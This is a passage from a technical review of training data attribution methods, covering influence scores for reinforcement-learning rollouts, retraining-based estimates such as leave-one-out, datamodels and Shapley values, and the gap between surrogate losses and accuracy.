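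The unit of attribution is a record, which contains one state, the action taken, the reward and the estimated advantage. The measurement function is

f(θ) = E[log π(a | s) · Â(s, a)]

where π is the policy with parameters θ. The average runs over states and actions from a fixed reference rollout, which the policy produced at the start of the round. A record's score is the dot product of ∇f and the gradient of the record's PPO objective, summed over the update steps that use the record. This is TracIn restricted to one round. A negative score means that training on the record pushes f down. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no clear counterfactual meaning.

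They reuse the round's own batch as the reference rollout, which gives the score a simple interpretation. At the start of the round, the policy gradient of record i is g_i = Â_i ∇log π(a_i | s_i), and ∇f is the average of these gradients over the n records in the batch. The score is then

g_i · (1/n) Σ g_j

so it measures how well a record agrees with the batch as a whole. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, use the same formula without defining a target at all. They drop attempts whose gradients oppose the mini-batch average, on the assumption that most attempts point in a useful direction. An error that most of the batch shares would therefore go undetected. The sum also includes g_i · g_i, which is never negative, so an attempt with a very large gradient can escape removal even if it opposes all the others. Leaving this term out gave better results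 in most of Jia and colleagues' tests.

Agreement with the batch is often a good guide. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages with the wrong sign, such as a positive advantage for a step away from the goal. Hu and colleagues also removed the negative-scoring records from individual rounds, repeated each round's training, and measured the policy's actual return. The return usually rose, whereas removing random records usually lowered it. The method could fail when ordinary PPO training was making the policy worse, as in one round of a driving task. This would be expected if the batch average pointed the wrong way.

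### Where the target agrees with expected return

At the reference policy, the gradient of f is E[Â(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]. By the policy-gradient theorem, which applies the score-function identity step by step, this is also the gradient of expected return, up to a constant factor, if the advantages are exact and the average weights states as the return does. Under these conditions, a method that uses only the gradient at the reference policy gives the same ranking for f as for expected return.

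The values of f and expected return can still diverge away from that policy. Suppose a task has one step, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy is right with probability p₀. The advantages are 1−p₀ and −p₀, so if a changed policy is right with probability p,

f = p₀(1−p₀) log(p/(1−p))

This is the log-odds surrogate with its weight fixed at its value under the reference policy. Its slope matches that of expected accuracy at p₀, but it keeps rising at the same rate after accuracy levels off.

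For example, suppose two prompts have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and a change in the training data raises the log-odds of success by 4 on the easier prompt and lowers them by 1 on the harder one. The average of f rises by 0.055, but average accuracy falls by 0.067. Longer tasks add another source of error, because f covers only the states in the reference rollout and a changed policy may reach others.

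### Following an attempt through later rounds

An attempt's effect can change sign after the round in which the model trains on it. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed individual samples while training a policy for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and measured f after different numbers of rounds. Some samples that helped stabilise the lander looked harmful at first but were beneficial in the long run, and other samples showed the reverse. One-round attribution also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

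They define a sample's long-run effect by removing one use of it from one mini-batch and then continuing training, with the changed policies generating the later attempts. If θ₋z denotes the resulting final parameters, the leave-one-out effect is

f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

where θ are the original final parameters and the final policy provides the reference rollout.

RL-IF estimates this effect without retraining by following the shift Δ that the removal causes in the parameters. Immediately after the removal, Δ = (η/b)∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate, b the mini-batch size and ℓ the PPO loss. At step j of each later round, the shift becomes

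Δ_j = (I − ηH_j)Δ_{j−1} + B_jΔ₀

Here H_j is the average Hessian of the loss on that step's mini-batch, and Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round, when the policy generated the round's attempts. The term with H_j is the optimisation effect, which carries the existing shift through another update. The term with B_j is the sampling effect:

B_j = −η × average of ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x | θ)ᵀ

where P(x | θ) is the probability of generating sample x. This uses the score-function identity for the training data instead of the metric, to estimate how the average gradient changes when some attempts become more likely. The final score is ∇fᵀΔ. As in MAGIC, one backward pass through the saved training run gives the scores for every sample.

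To test the estimator, Liu and colleagues trained policies for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, over two rounds. They chose 100 random groups of 4,096 samples, removed one group at a time, and retrained 32 times without it, using new attempts in the later round. The table gives the LDS, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
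| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues recorded each retrained policy's validation loss, which is the surrogate, rather than its return. The LDS therefore doesn't show how well RL-IF predicts changes in return. They prove that, with exact advantages, changes in the surrogate and in return agree to first order when a removal barely moves the parameters. But removing thousands of samples can move the parameters much further, so the agreement is least certain for the kind of removal they tested. Measuring the return of the same retrained policies would show whether it holds.

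The correlations are low even for the surrogate. Assuming independent errors, RL-IF's lead over TracIn is less than two standard errors on each task.

The nearly identical results for the two versions of RL-IF suggest that one can often save computation by ignoring the sampling effect. However, two rounds give this effect little time to build up, and the theorem that bounds it assumes a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds since the removal. In FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher than for the two robots and the loss was much less curved, including the sampling effect appeared to help. The correlation with the measured effects of removing single samples was 0.69 with both the sampling and optimisation effects, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn, although the last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16.

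### Filtering attempts during training

Both groups also used their scores to filter training data, and here they judged the results by actual return. Hu and colleagues' method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), discards some of the negative-scoring records before each round's updates. Across six tasks, it took 20% to 67% fewer rounds than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. Random filtering did worse than no filtering. For each task, the researchers tried several values for the share of negative records to discard and then chose one, which probably makes the results look somewhat better. Discarding all the negative records was often worse than discarding only some, which suggests that the records' effects do not simply add up.

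Liu and colleagues' filtering method, RINSE, first trains normally for up to five rounds and scores the samples with the optimisation-only version of RL-IF. It then returns to the starting policy and retrains on the same data without the lowest-scoring samples. The table shows each method's highest average return and the time RINSE took to approach or match PPO's best performance, as a percentage of PPO's time.

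| Task | PPO | IIF | RINSE | RINSE's time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 734 | 862 | 1,643 | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,317 | 1,438 | 1,470 | 64% |
| LunarLander | 99 | 195 | 195 | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 48 | 111 | 146 | 68% |
| Hopper | 365 | 404 | 431 | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 116% |

RINSE needed 43% fewer rollouts than PPO on average, but scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer. Its large gain on Ant has a standard error of about 409. Part of the improvement comes from a rule that ends the initial training early when the measured return falls. Without this rule, progress on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic.

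Both papers also trained the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic continuations of prompts. One classifier supplied the rewards, and a different one measured toxicity on prompts from another dataset. Hu and colleagues treated each prompt and its whole response as one record. When they used f as the target, filtering sped up early training, but the final toxicity was about the same as with PPO. They then replaced f with the log-probability of the whole response multiplied by the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's reward arrives. With this target, filtering reduced toxicity more than PPO did and cut total training time by about a factor of four.

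RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. The comparison may understate what IIF can do, because Liu and colleagues set the discard ratio to 10% for both RINSE and IIF, whereas IIF had discarded about half the data in its original experiment. At the same level of toxicity, RINSE's continuations were at least as fluent and varied as those of the model trained without filtering.

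### Training language models on checkable answers

When a checker can verify answers, as in maths, the prompts usually come from a fixed dataset even though the attempts do not. CROPI, the method in Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, therefore scores prompts. If J(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, the influence of training prompt x on test prompt x′ is

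∇J(x) · ∇J(x′)

In principle, this attributes expected accuracy, but the method uses GRPO's rescaled rewards, divides by response length and scales the gradients to unit length, so it weights prompts differently than expected accuracy does.

Generating new attempts took about nine times as long as computing gradients, so CROPI reuses attempts from the original model and adjusts for how much more or less likely the current model is to produce each token. The researchers compared the gradients from stored and new attempts on 50 problems, and the cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of them. However, CROPI excludes prompts that the original model always or never solved in the stored attempts, even if the model later starts to solve some of them.

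With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CROPI rescored the prompts every 200 steps and trained on the top 10%. After 1,000 steps, accuracy on the targeted benchmarks was 70.3%, compared with 69.4% when training on all the prompts and 68.0% when training on a random 10% in each phase. Scoring the prompts only once gave 68.7%, so updating the scores seems to matter. Full-data training needed 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI and took more than twice as long to reach 70% accuracy.

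The differences in final accuracy are small enough that measuring them requires many training seeds. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight rules for selecting or reweighting attempts, with 12 seeds each. Ordinary GRPO training raised average accuracy by 7.8 points, but none of the rules was clearly better than using all the attempts equally. The rules used signals such as success rates and advantage sizes, not gradient attribution, so the result doesn't refute CROPI, but it does show that plausible data selection can change training without reliably improving accuracy. The choice of metric also mattered. In a separate comparison of nine methods, the ranking on six mostly mathematical benchmarks had a correlation of −0.33 with the ranking on a balanced set of 12.

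*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses a different surrogate, the cross-entropy loss on human-preferred worked solutions. Its method, I-PPO, keeps an attempt only if the attempt's gradient agrees with the gradient of that loss. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, I-PPO raised exact-match accuracy by 6 to 13 points over PPO across five models, and majority-vote accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The loss measures how likely the model is to write the worked solutions, so an attempt that improves accuracy through a different line of reasoning may get a low score. The results show that the filter is useful, but they don't establish that it identifies the attempts that raised accuracy.

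*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution to individual attempts when the cause is known. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and gave bonus rewards to some early attempts that answered a nonsense word with a particular nonsense token. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded attempts and retraining lowered the rate of this response by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

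Gradient methods found training steps containing the rewarded attempts at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking steps by gradient size alone, without any target, did about as well. The bonuses created reward differences within groups that would otherwise have contributed no gradient, so the affected steps had larger gradients.

Nautiyal then generated new attempts and tested whether gradients could distinguish those containing the token from others at the same prompt. A simple measure of fluency did at least as well as the gradient methods. After controlling for fluency, the probability of ranking an attempt with the token above one without it was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. Generating another set of attempts from the second seed's model lowered its figure from 0.62 to 0.53, so the result was unstable even for a single trained model.

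The gradient of the nonsense token alone gave a more consistent signal. On all three seeds, it aligned with a target that Nautiyal built from places where the token occurred in real responses, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30. It did not align with a target built by artificially placing the token at the start of a reply. Scoring parts of an attempt may therefore work better than scoring the whole, at least for a behaviour that a single token can express. This has not been tested for behaviours spread across a whole response, such as flattery.

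## Measuring the metric directly by retraining

Retraining a model on changed data measures how the change affects any metric, whether it comes from an answer key, a judge or a robot's success check. The result includes effects that the influence formula leaves out, such as the new attempts a model generates when its reinforcement learning takes a different course. The drawbacks are the compute it takes and the statistical noise in the result.

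### Leaving out one example

Write V(S) for the metric of a model trained on data S, and D for the full training set. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

V(D) − V(D without i)

averaged over training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that measuring this for all n examples with a standard error of σ takes on the order of n/σ² runs. With 50,000 training images and a σ of 0.1, that is about five million models, and 0.1 is still a large error in the probability of classifying a test image correctly.

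Studies that do retrain without single examples therefore test only a few. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen sequences, repeating the whole process with 50 seeds for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting parameters and data order, and removing a sequence shortened its batch without shifting later ones. After averaging over seeds, the scores of two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured changes in loss. Both are modest but clearly positive, which fits Mlodozeniec and colleagues' view that leave-one-out tests are noisy rather than fundamentally flawed.

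In a larger training set, a single example's effect can disappear before training ends. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, with eight seeds for each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in an early batch with one containing a short passage. Fifty steps later, for every seed, models that had seen one of the two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, they could not detect a difference for either passage. For one of the passages, this is weak evidence of forgetting, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than the original one. They measured loss on the passage itself, which should be far more sensitive to training on that passage than accuracy on unrelated questions would be.

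### How much noise to expect in accuracy

If a model answers 50% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs on separate sets of questions, it is 2.2 points. Both figures leave out any differences in overall accuracy between seeds.

Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because many questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose models trained on this data always get 400 questions right, always get 400 wrong, and get each of the other 200 right in half of the training runs, independently of each other. The table gives the standard error, in points, of the difference in accuracy between two training sets.

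| Runs per training set | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

Extra seeds barely reduce the error when the two sets of questions differ, because the sets still differ in difficulty. With the same questions, the error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. These smaller errors apply only to accuracy on these 1,000 questions. The effect on other questions of the same kind is less certain, because changing the data may help on some questions and hurt on others.

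An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% significance level. In this example, detecting an effect of 1 point takes about eight runs per training set, an effect of 0.1 points takes about 800, and an effect of 0.01 points takes about 78,000.

Training paired runs with the same seed, as *LoRIF* does, can reduce the noise further, but only while the runs stay similar. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, changing one sequence moved the final weights by up to 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Models that differ this much can disagree on borderline questions for reasons unrelated to what a model learns from the sequence.

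### Leaving out a group

Feldman and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, show that a group's effect is much easier to measure than a single image's. They identified 1,015 pairs in which a training image strongly affected the model's accuracy on a particular test image. They then compared 100 runs with and without all the training images in these pairs. Removing the images lowered accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 76.06% to 73.52%.

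The standard deviation between runs was 0.28 points with the full data and 0.25 without the group. Even with a single run of each, the difference would have had a standard error of 0.38 points, so the fall of 2.54 points would have been obvious. But the fall averages only 0.0025 points for each of the roughly 1,000 training images in the group, which is equivalent to a quarter of one test image. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 180,000 runs with the image and as many without it. Most other training images probably have smaller effects.

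A training image's effect on one test image is much easier to measure than its effect on overall accuracy. If a training image raises the probability of a correct answer on a particular test image by 0.3, about 45 training runs with it and 45 without are enough to measure the effect. But there are 500 million possible pairs of training and test images, and it is hard to know which ones to test.

The result of removing a group also depends on how one chooses the group and what one compares it with. The 888 test images in Feldman and Zhang's pairs account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images were therefore the ones that mattered for this particular test set, and accuracy would probably fall less on new test images.

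Removing any large group also leaves less data to learn from. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images that the models had memorised most strongly lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, but removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6, so only about 0.8 points reflect the choice of images. When the number of passes through the data is fixed, a smaller training set also means fewer training steps, so random removal is a better baseline than the full-data model.

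### Training on random subsets

One can measure the effects of all the training examples together by training many models on random subsets, because each model then provides information about every example. Feldman and Zhang estimate the influence of training image i on test image j as

P(j is correct | i in the subset) − P(j is correct | i not in the subset)

where each probability is the share of the trained models that classify j correctly. This works directly on correctness, with no need for a surrogate.

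They used subsets containing 70% of the data and trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. With t models, the mean squared error of each estimate is at most about

1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t)

because about 30% of the models leave out any given image and 70% include it. The typical error is therefore at most 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.049 with 2,000, however many training images there are. As a check, Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimate with two separate sets of 2,000 models. The sets yielded 1,095 and 1,062 strong pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

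The estimate measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining. Suppose two training images are identical, and a model classifies a certain test image correctly if it has seen either one. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other copy stays in the dataset. In a random 70% subset, the other copy is missing about 30% of the time, so each has an influence of about 0.3. The estimate is therefore more useful for finding the source of a behaviour in a dataset with many near-duplicates, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting a single copy. The models trained on subsets are also weaker than the one of interest. On CIFAR-100, models trained on 70% of the data averaged 72.3% accuracy, compared with 76% for the full data.

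For overall accuracy, the subset design is far more efficient than leave-one-out, but still takes enormous compute. With the variation that Feldman and Zhang observed between their subset models, detecting an effect of 0.0025 points would take about 540,000 models. The same models could be used to estimate the effect of each of the 50,000 training images, whereas leave-one-out takes about 360,000 runs for one image.

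### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues use random subsets to fit a regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. For one test image, let f(S_k) be the output of a model trained on subset S_k, and let 1_k be a list with a 1 for every training example in S_k and a 0 for every other. The datamodel is the list of weights w that minimises

(1/m) Σ (w·1_k − f(S_k))² + λ Σ |w_i|

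over the m trained models. (There is also a constant term, omitted here.) The weight w_i estimates how much example i adds to the output. The second sum is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training examples. To predict the effect of removing a group, one adds up its weights.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data, and about four million models in total across two datasets and several subset sizes. This was feasible because each half-data model took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, and the same models could be reused for every test image. On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual average outputs was above 0.99.

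They used the margin as the output, for the statistical reasons given earlier, but the regression works with any numerical output. With no penalty and enough models, a datamodel for correctness gives almost the same weights as Feldman and Zhang's difference in probabilities. The penalty can reduce the number of models needed if few examples are influential, as it assumes. *STRIDE* (2026) relies on the same assumption to recover the effects of single examples from measurements on subsets, although it attributes loss rather than correctness.

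### Data Shapley

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply it to training data, with test accuracy as the payoff. An example's value is its average contribution to subsets of every size:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / N(S)

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and N(S) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. If either of two identical examples is enough for a correct answer, each gets a value of 0.5.

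Computing this exactly would take a model for every possible subset. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, estimates it as follows:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Train on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, recording the metric each time.
3. Credit each example with the change in the metric when it joins.
4. Stop once the metric is within a set tolerance of its value for the full data, and credit the remaining examples with zero.
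5. Repeat with new random orders until the averages settle.

For 1,000 examples, each order requires training up to 1,000 models. Ghorbani and Zou mostly used models that train quickly, such as logistic regression or the last layer of an image classifier. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, where they could compute the exact values, the correlation between the estimated and exact values was 0.98 to 0.99.

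Shapley values add up across metrics, so a training example's value for average accuracy is the average of its values for the individual test questions. This does not hold for F1 or for majority voting over a whole set of predictions, so for those one has to compute the value from the combined metric.

Retraining is more practical for groups of examples. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from each of 22 British health centres by how much it improved predictions of cancer diagnoses. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, apparently because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not distinguish patients from healthy people there. The values also depend on the type of model. Across ten cancers, the centres' rankings under different types of model had average rank correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5.

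Shapley values are also sensitive to the randomness of training, because they give a lot of weight to nearly complete subsets, where one more example changes the metric by less than the noise. The Banzhaf value reduces this problem by giving every subset equal weight. Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of its examples, so the Banzhaf value nearly equals Feldman and Zhang's estimate with half-size subsets. In one experiment, *Data Banzhaf* (2022) reports an average rank correlation under training noise of 0.86 for Banzhaf values and 0.04 for Shapley values. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports that Banzhaf rankings are also more robust to the choice of metric, with a score of 0.57 against 0.17 on a dataset of handwritten digits.

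### Data valuation by reinforcement learning

The score-function estimator can also be applied to the choice of training data. Suppose each training example i enters the training set with probability h_i, independently of the others, and let s_i be 1 if it enters and 0 if it doesn't. If π(s) is the probability of the whole selection s, the expected metric has the gradient

∇E[V(s)] = E[V(s) ∇log π(s)]

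The metric V is only a number here, so neither the metric nor the training process needs a derivative. For a single probability h_i, the formula reduces to

E[V | i included] − E[V | i left out]

This is Feldman and Zhang's quantity, except that the subset size varies. Training on random subsets therefore gives a score-function estimate that samples the training data instead of the model's output.

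*Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) uses this gradient to learn the inclusion probabilities. A small network reads each training example and outputs its probability. The algorithm draws 2,000 examples, keeps each with its assigned probability, trains the main model on the selected ones for 200 steps, and measures the loss on a small validation set. It then adjusts the network to make selections with a low validation loss more likely, using the average of recent losses as a baseline. The final probabilities are the data values.

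Because the main model continues training from one selection to the next, the process takes only about twice as long as ordinary training. Yoon and colleagues used validation loss in their algorithm, but accuracy could replace it.

This method saves compute, but its values are harder to interpret. The algorithm uses each validation result to assign credit among 2,000 inclusion decisions, and that result also depends on what the main model learned from earlier selections. The values indicate which examples the algorithm learned to select, so an example with a value of 0.9 does not necessarily contribute three times as much as one with 0.3. They are better suited to finding mislabelled or irrelevant data than to predicting how accuracy would change if examples were removed.

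### Cheaper variants and what they give up

Grouping the data by source or contributor leaves fewer and larger effects to estimate, but doesn't show differences within a group. Even then, retraining an image generator for many combinations of contributors takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values for properties of the whole model by fine-tuning a sparsified model instead of fully retraining. The same compute then covers more combinations, but the results are accurate only if the fine-tuned model behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data.

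**Retraining only the last layer.** Feldman and Zhang cut training time by a factor of 720 by training the network once on all the data and then refitting only its last layer on each subset, but this largely failed. With full retraining, they found 18,099 CIFAR-100 images for which including the image in the training set raised the model's accuracy on it by at least 0.25. With last-layer retraining, they found 38. The fixed layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when refitting the last layer removed little of its effect.

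**Further training from the final model.** Outside researchers often have a finished model but not the means to repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose training the finished model a little more, once with all the data and once without example i. The score is

E[g(further training without i) − g(further training on all data)]

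where g is the measurement and the average runs over random data orders. Subtracting the second term removes the change that any further training would cause. The score measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which can differ from how much the example contributed originally. A fact that the model has learned thoroughly may survive further training without its source.

Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds, but 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and measured the loss on separate test examples. Accuracy would work poorly in this design, because leaving one example out of brief further training rarely changes an answer.

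Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, used many small training runs to train AirRep, a model that predicts the results of retraining. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter language model separately on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on separate test examples. AirRep converts texts into vectors and learns to rank the subsets by how much they help on a given test example. It combines the examples in a subset using a weighted average that gives more weight to those most relevant to the test example, without requiring the subset's effect to equal the sum of its examples' individual effects.

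Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on examples from four datasets it had not been trained on. Its average LDS was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method. AirRep also worked for models of up to 7 billion parameters without new training runs. With training from scratch included, a smaller version used less total compute than the gradient method LoGra after about 475,000 examples.

AirRep never differentiates the measurement, so one could train it on accuracy or judge scores instead of loss. Sun and colleagues chose loss because it applies to every language task and tends to track task metrics. With accuracy, many pairs of subsets would differ by less than the noise, so AirRep would probably need more runs to learn to rank them. AirRep can miss effects that its training data did not contain. It was worse than an ordinary text-similarity model at matching safe and unsafe examples,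 probably because its training conversations included no harmful content.

**Training on the validation data.** Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, swap the roles of the two datasets. A small training step on example x lowers the loss on validation example z by approximately

η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(x)

where η is the step size. The expression stays the same if x and z change places, so a step on z lowers the loss on x by the same amount. One can therefore record the loss on every candidate training example, train briefly on the validation set, and record the losses again. The examples whose loss falls most should be the most useful for training. This takes one short training run and two passes over the candidates, with no gradients for individual examples.

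In most of Jain and colleagues' tests, data selected by their method gave a lower test loss than data selected by LESS, a gradient-based method. But the symmetry holds only for small steps and when the measurement is a loss that one can train on. For a metric such as a judge score, one could replace training on validation data with a small reinforcement learning step that raises the expected score. By the same first-order argument, this gives the similarity between each training example's gradient and the gradient of the expected score. Jain and colleagues do not test this version.

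### When to retrain

Direct retraining is the best choice when there are few groups to compare, each run takes little compute and the effects are likely to be large. To compare five data sources with ten seeds each, a developer would train 60 models, including ten on the full data. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, this would detect effects of about 0.9 points. Fine-tuning runs often take little enough compute to make this practical, and the result doesn't depend on assumptions about gradients or surrogates. Retraining is also worthwhile before an important decision, such as permanently discarding a data source, even if a method that uses less compute has already ranked the data.

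For thousands of individual examples, or for a large model's pretraining data, retraining is mainly useful for checking a method that needs less compute. Groups are better for this than single examples because their effects are more stable, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes. But random groups may not differ enough when the metric is overall accuracy. The accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's models varied by about 0.3 points when they were trained on different 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and by 0.28 points when they were trained on identical data, so a ranking of those subsets by accuracy would mostly reflect the random seeds. A more informative check compares correctness on individual questions, averaged over several seeds per subset, or uses groups that differ more, such as the highest-ranked examples and an equal number of random ones.

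## How far surrogate attributions depart from the metric

An attribution computed with a surrogate can be wrong about the metric for two reasons. The scores may mispredict how the surrogate responds to a change in the training data (attribution error), or the surrogate may respond to that change differently from the metric (surrogate error).

Retraining on random subsets of the data can measure how well attribution scores predict the surrogate and how well they predict the metric. For each subset, we add up the attribution scores of its examples and retrain the model on it. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares these sums with the retrained models' surrogate values, but a person who wants to explain accuracy needs to know how the sums compare with accuracy.

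In the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, the LDS ranged from 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses gradients to handle very large training sets, to 0.98 for MAGIC. The test recorded only loss, so that whole range is attribution error. If S has a correlation of only 0.4 with accuracy, even perfect predictions of S would have the same correlation with accuracy.

Quirke and colleagues' removal test on a larger model has the same limit. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model mostly on text related to biological hazards, used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to biosecurity questions, and retrained it without the top 10%. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. This is strong evidence that MAGIC found tokens that matter for the loss, but it doesn't show how many more questions the model gets wrong. There could be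 none if the loss rose mainly on questions it had already failed.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow the effect of an example through the later training steps. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, although developers usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Matching the formula to AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for a GPT-2 model. The learning rate mattered even more for a small image network, where the corrected method scored 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. These gains concern validation loss and do not bring the loss closer to accuracy.

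### Why two decent correlations guarantee little

Attribution scores may fail to predict the metric even when they predict the surrogate fairly well and the surrogate tracks the metric fairly well, because correlation is not transitive.

Write a for the correlation between A and S, b for the correlation between S and M, and c for the correlation between A and M. Subtract the mean from each list of numbers and treat the result as an arrow in space. The correlation of two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between A and M can be as large as the sum of the other two angles and as small as their difference, which gives

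ab − √((1−a²)(1−b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²))

| Attribution with surrogate (a) | Surrogate with metric (b) | Product ab | Lowest possible c | Highest possible c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | −0.37 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

c is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.7 are slightly too low, because their squares sum to 0.98. The same limits apply to rank correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks, and to averages over a common set of test questions.

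The product ab is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known. It is exact if the attribution errors are unrelated to the part of the metric that the surrogate misses, but they can easily be related. Suppose the average loss on worked solutions depends partly on stock phrases and partly on the reasoning, and an attribution method predicts only the effect on the phrases. If the data that teaches the phrases tends to crowd out data that teaches the reasoning, the attribution scores will correlate positively with the loss reduction and negatively with accuracy.

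In the table's third row, the attribution is as good as MAGIC's but the surrogate is poor, so c is confined to a narrow range around 0.4. Better attribution brings c closer to b but does not raise b.

### How well surrogates track accuracy across training sets

Developers of attribution methods noticed surrogate error early. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects fine-tuning data whose gradients resemble those of a few examples from a target task, with the aim of lowering the loss on those examples. In an appendix, Xia and colleagues plotted validation loss and accuracy at successive checkpoints for three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and found that a lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy. They suggested that a different objective might work better for accuracy.

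LESS still improved accuracy. Llama 2 7B scored 50.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when trained on the 5% of the data that LESS selected, compared with 46.5 when trained on a random 5%. The checkpoints are also indirect evidence for attribution, because they differ in how long the model trained, not in which data it trained on.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ordered a pool of instruction data by similarity to examples from a target task, split it into ten equal parts, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. They did this for five tasks and three similarity measures, including the gradients from LESS and an off-the-shelf text encoder called EMBED.

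With LESS gradients, closer data gave a lower loss on all five tasks, and usually a better test score on four of them. With the other two measures, similarity was a poor guide to loss. But when Nayak and colleagues compared the tenth of the data that each method ranked closest, EMBED's selection gave better test scores than LESS's on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Choosing between these two datasets by loss would therefore usually have meant picking the one with the lower test score.

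The pattern was similar with larger selections of up to 10,000 examples. LESS had the lowest loss on every task but the best test score on only three of the five. With a different pool of data, LESS's similarity scores still tracked the loss closely but tracked the test scores less consistently, and the other two measures matched or beat LESS on test scores. Random selection was often competitive. Some of this gap may reflect overfitting to the handful of examples that guided the selection rather than surrogate error in the strict sense, because Nayak and colleagues measured the loss on those examples and performance on separate test questions.

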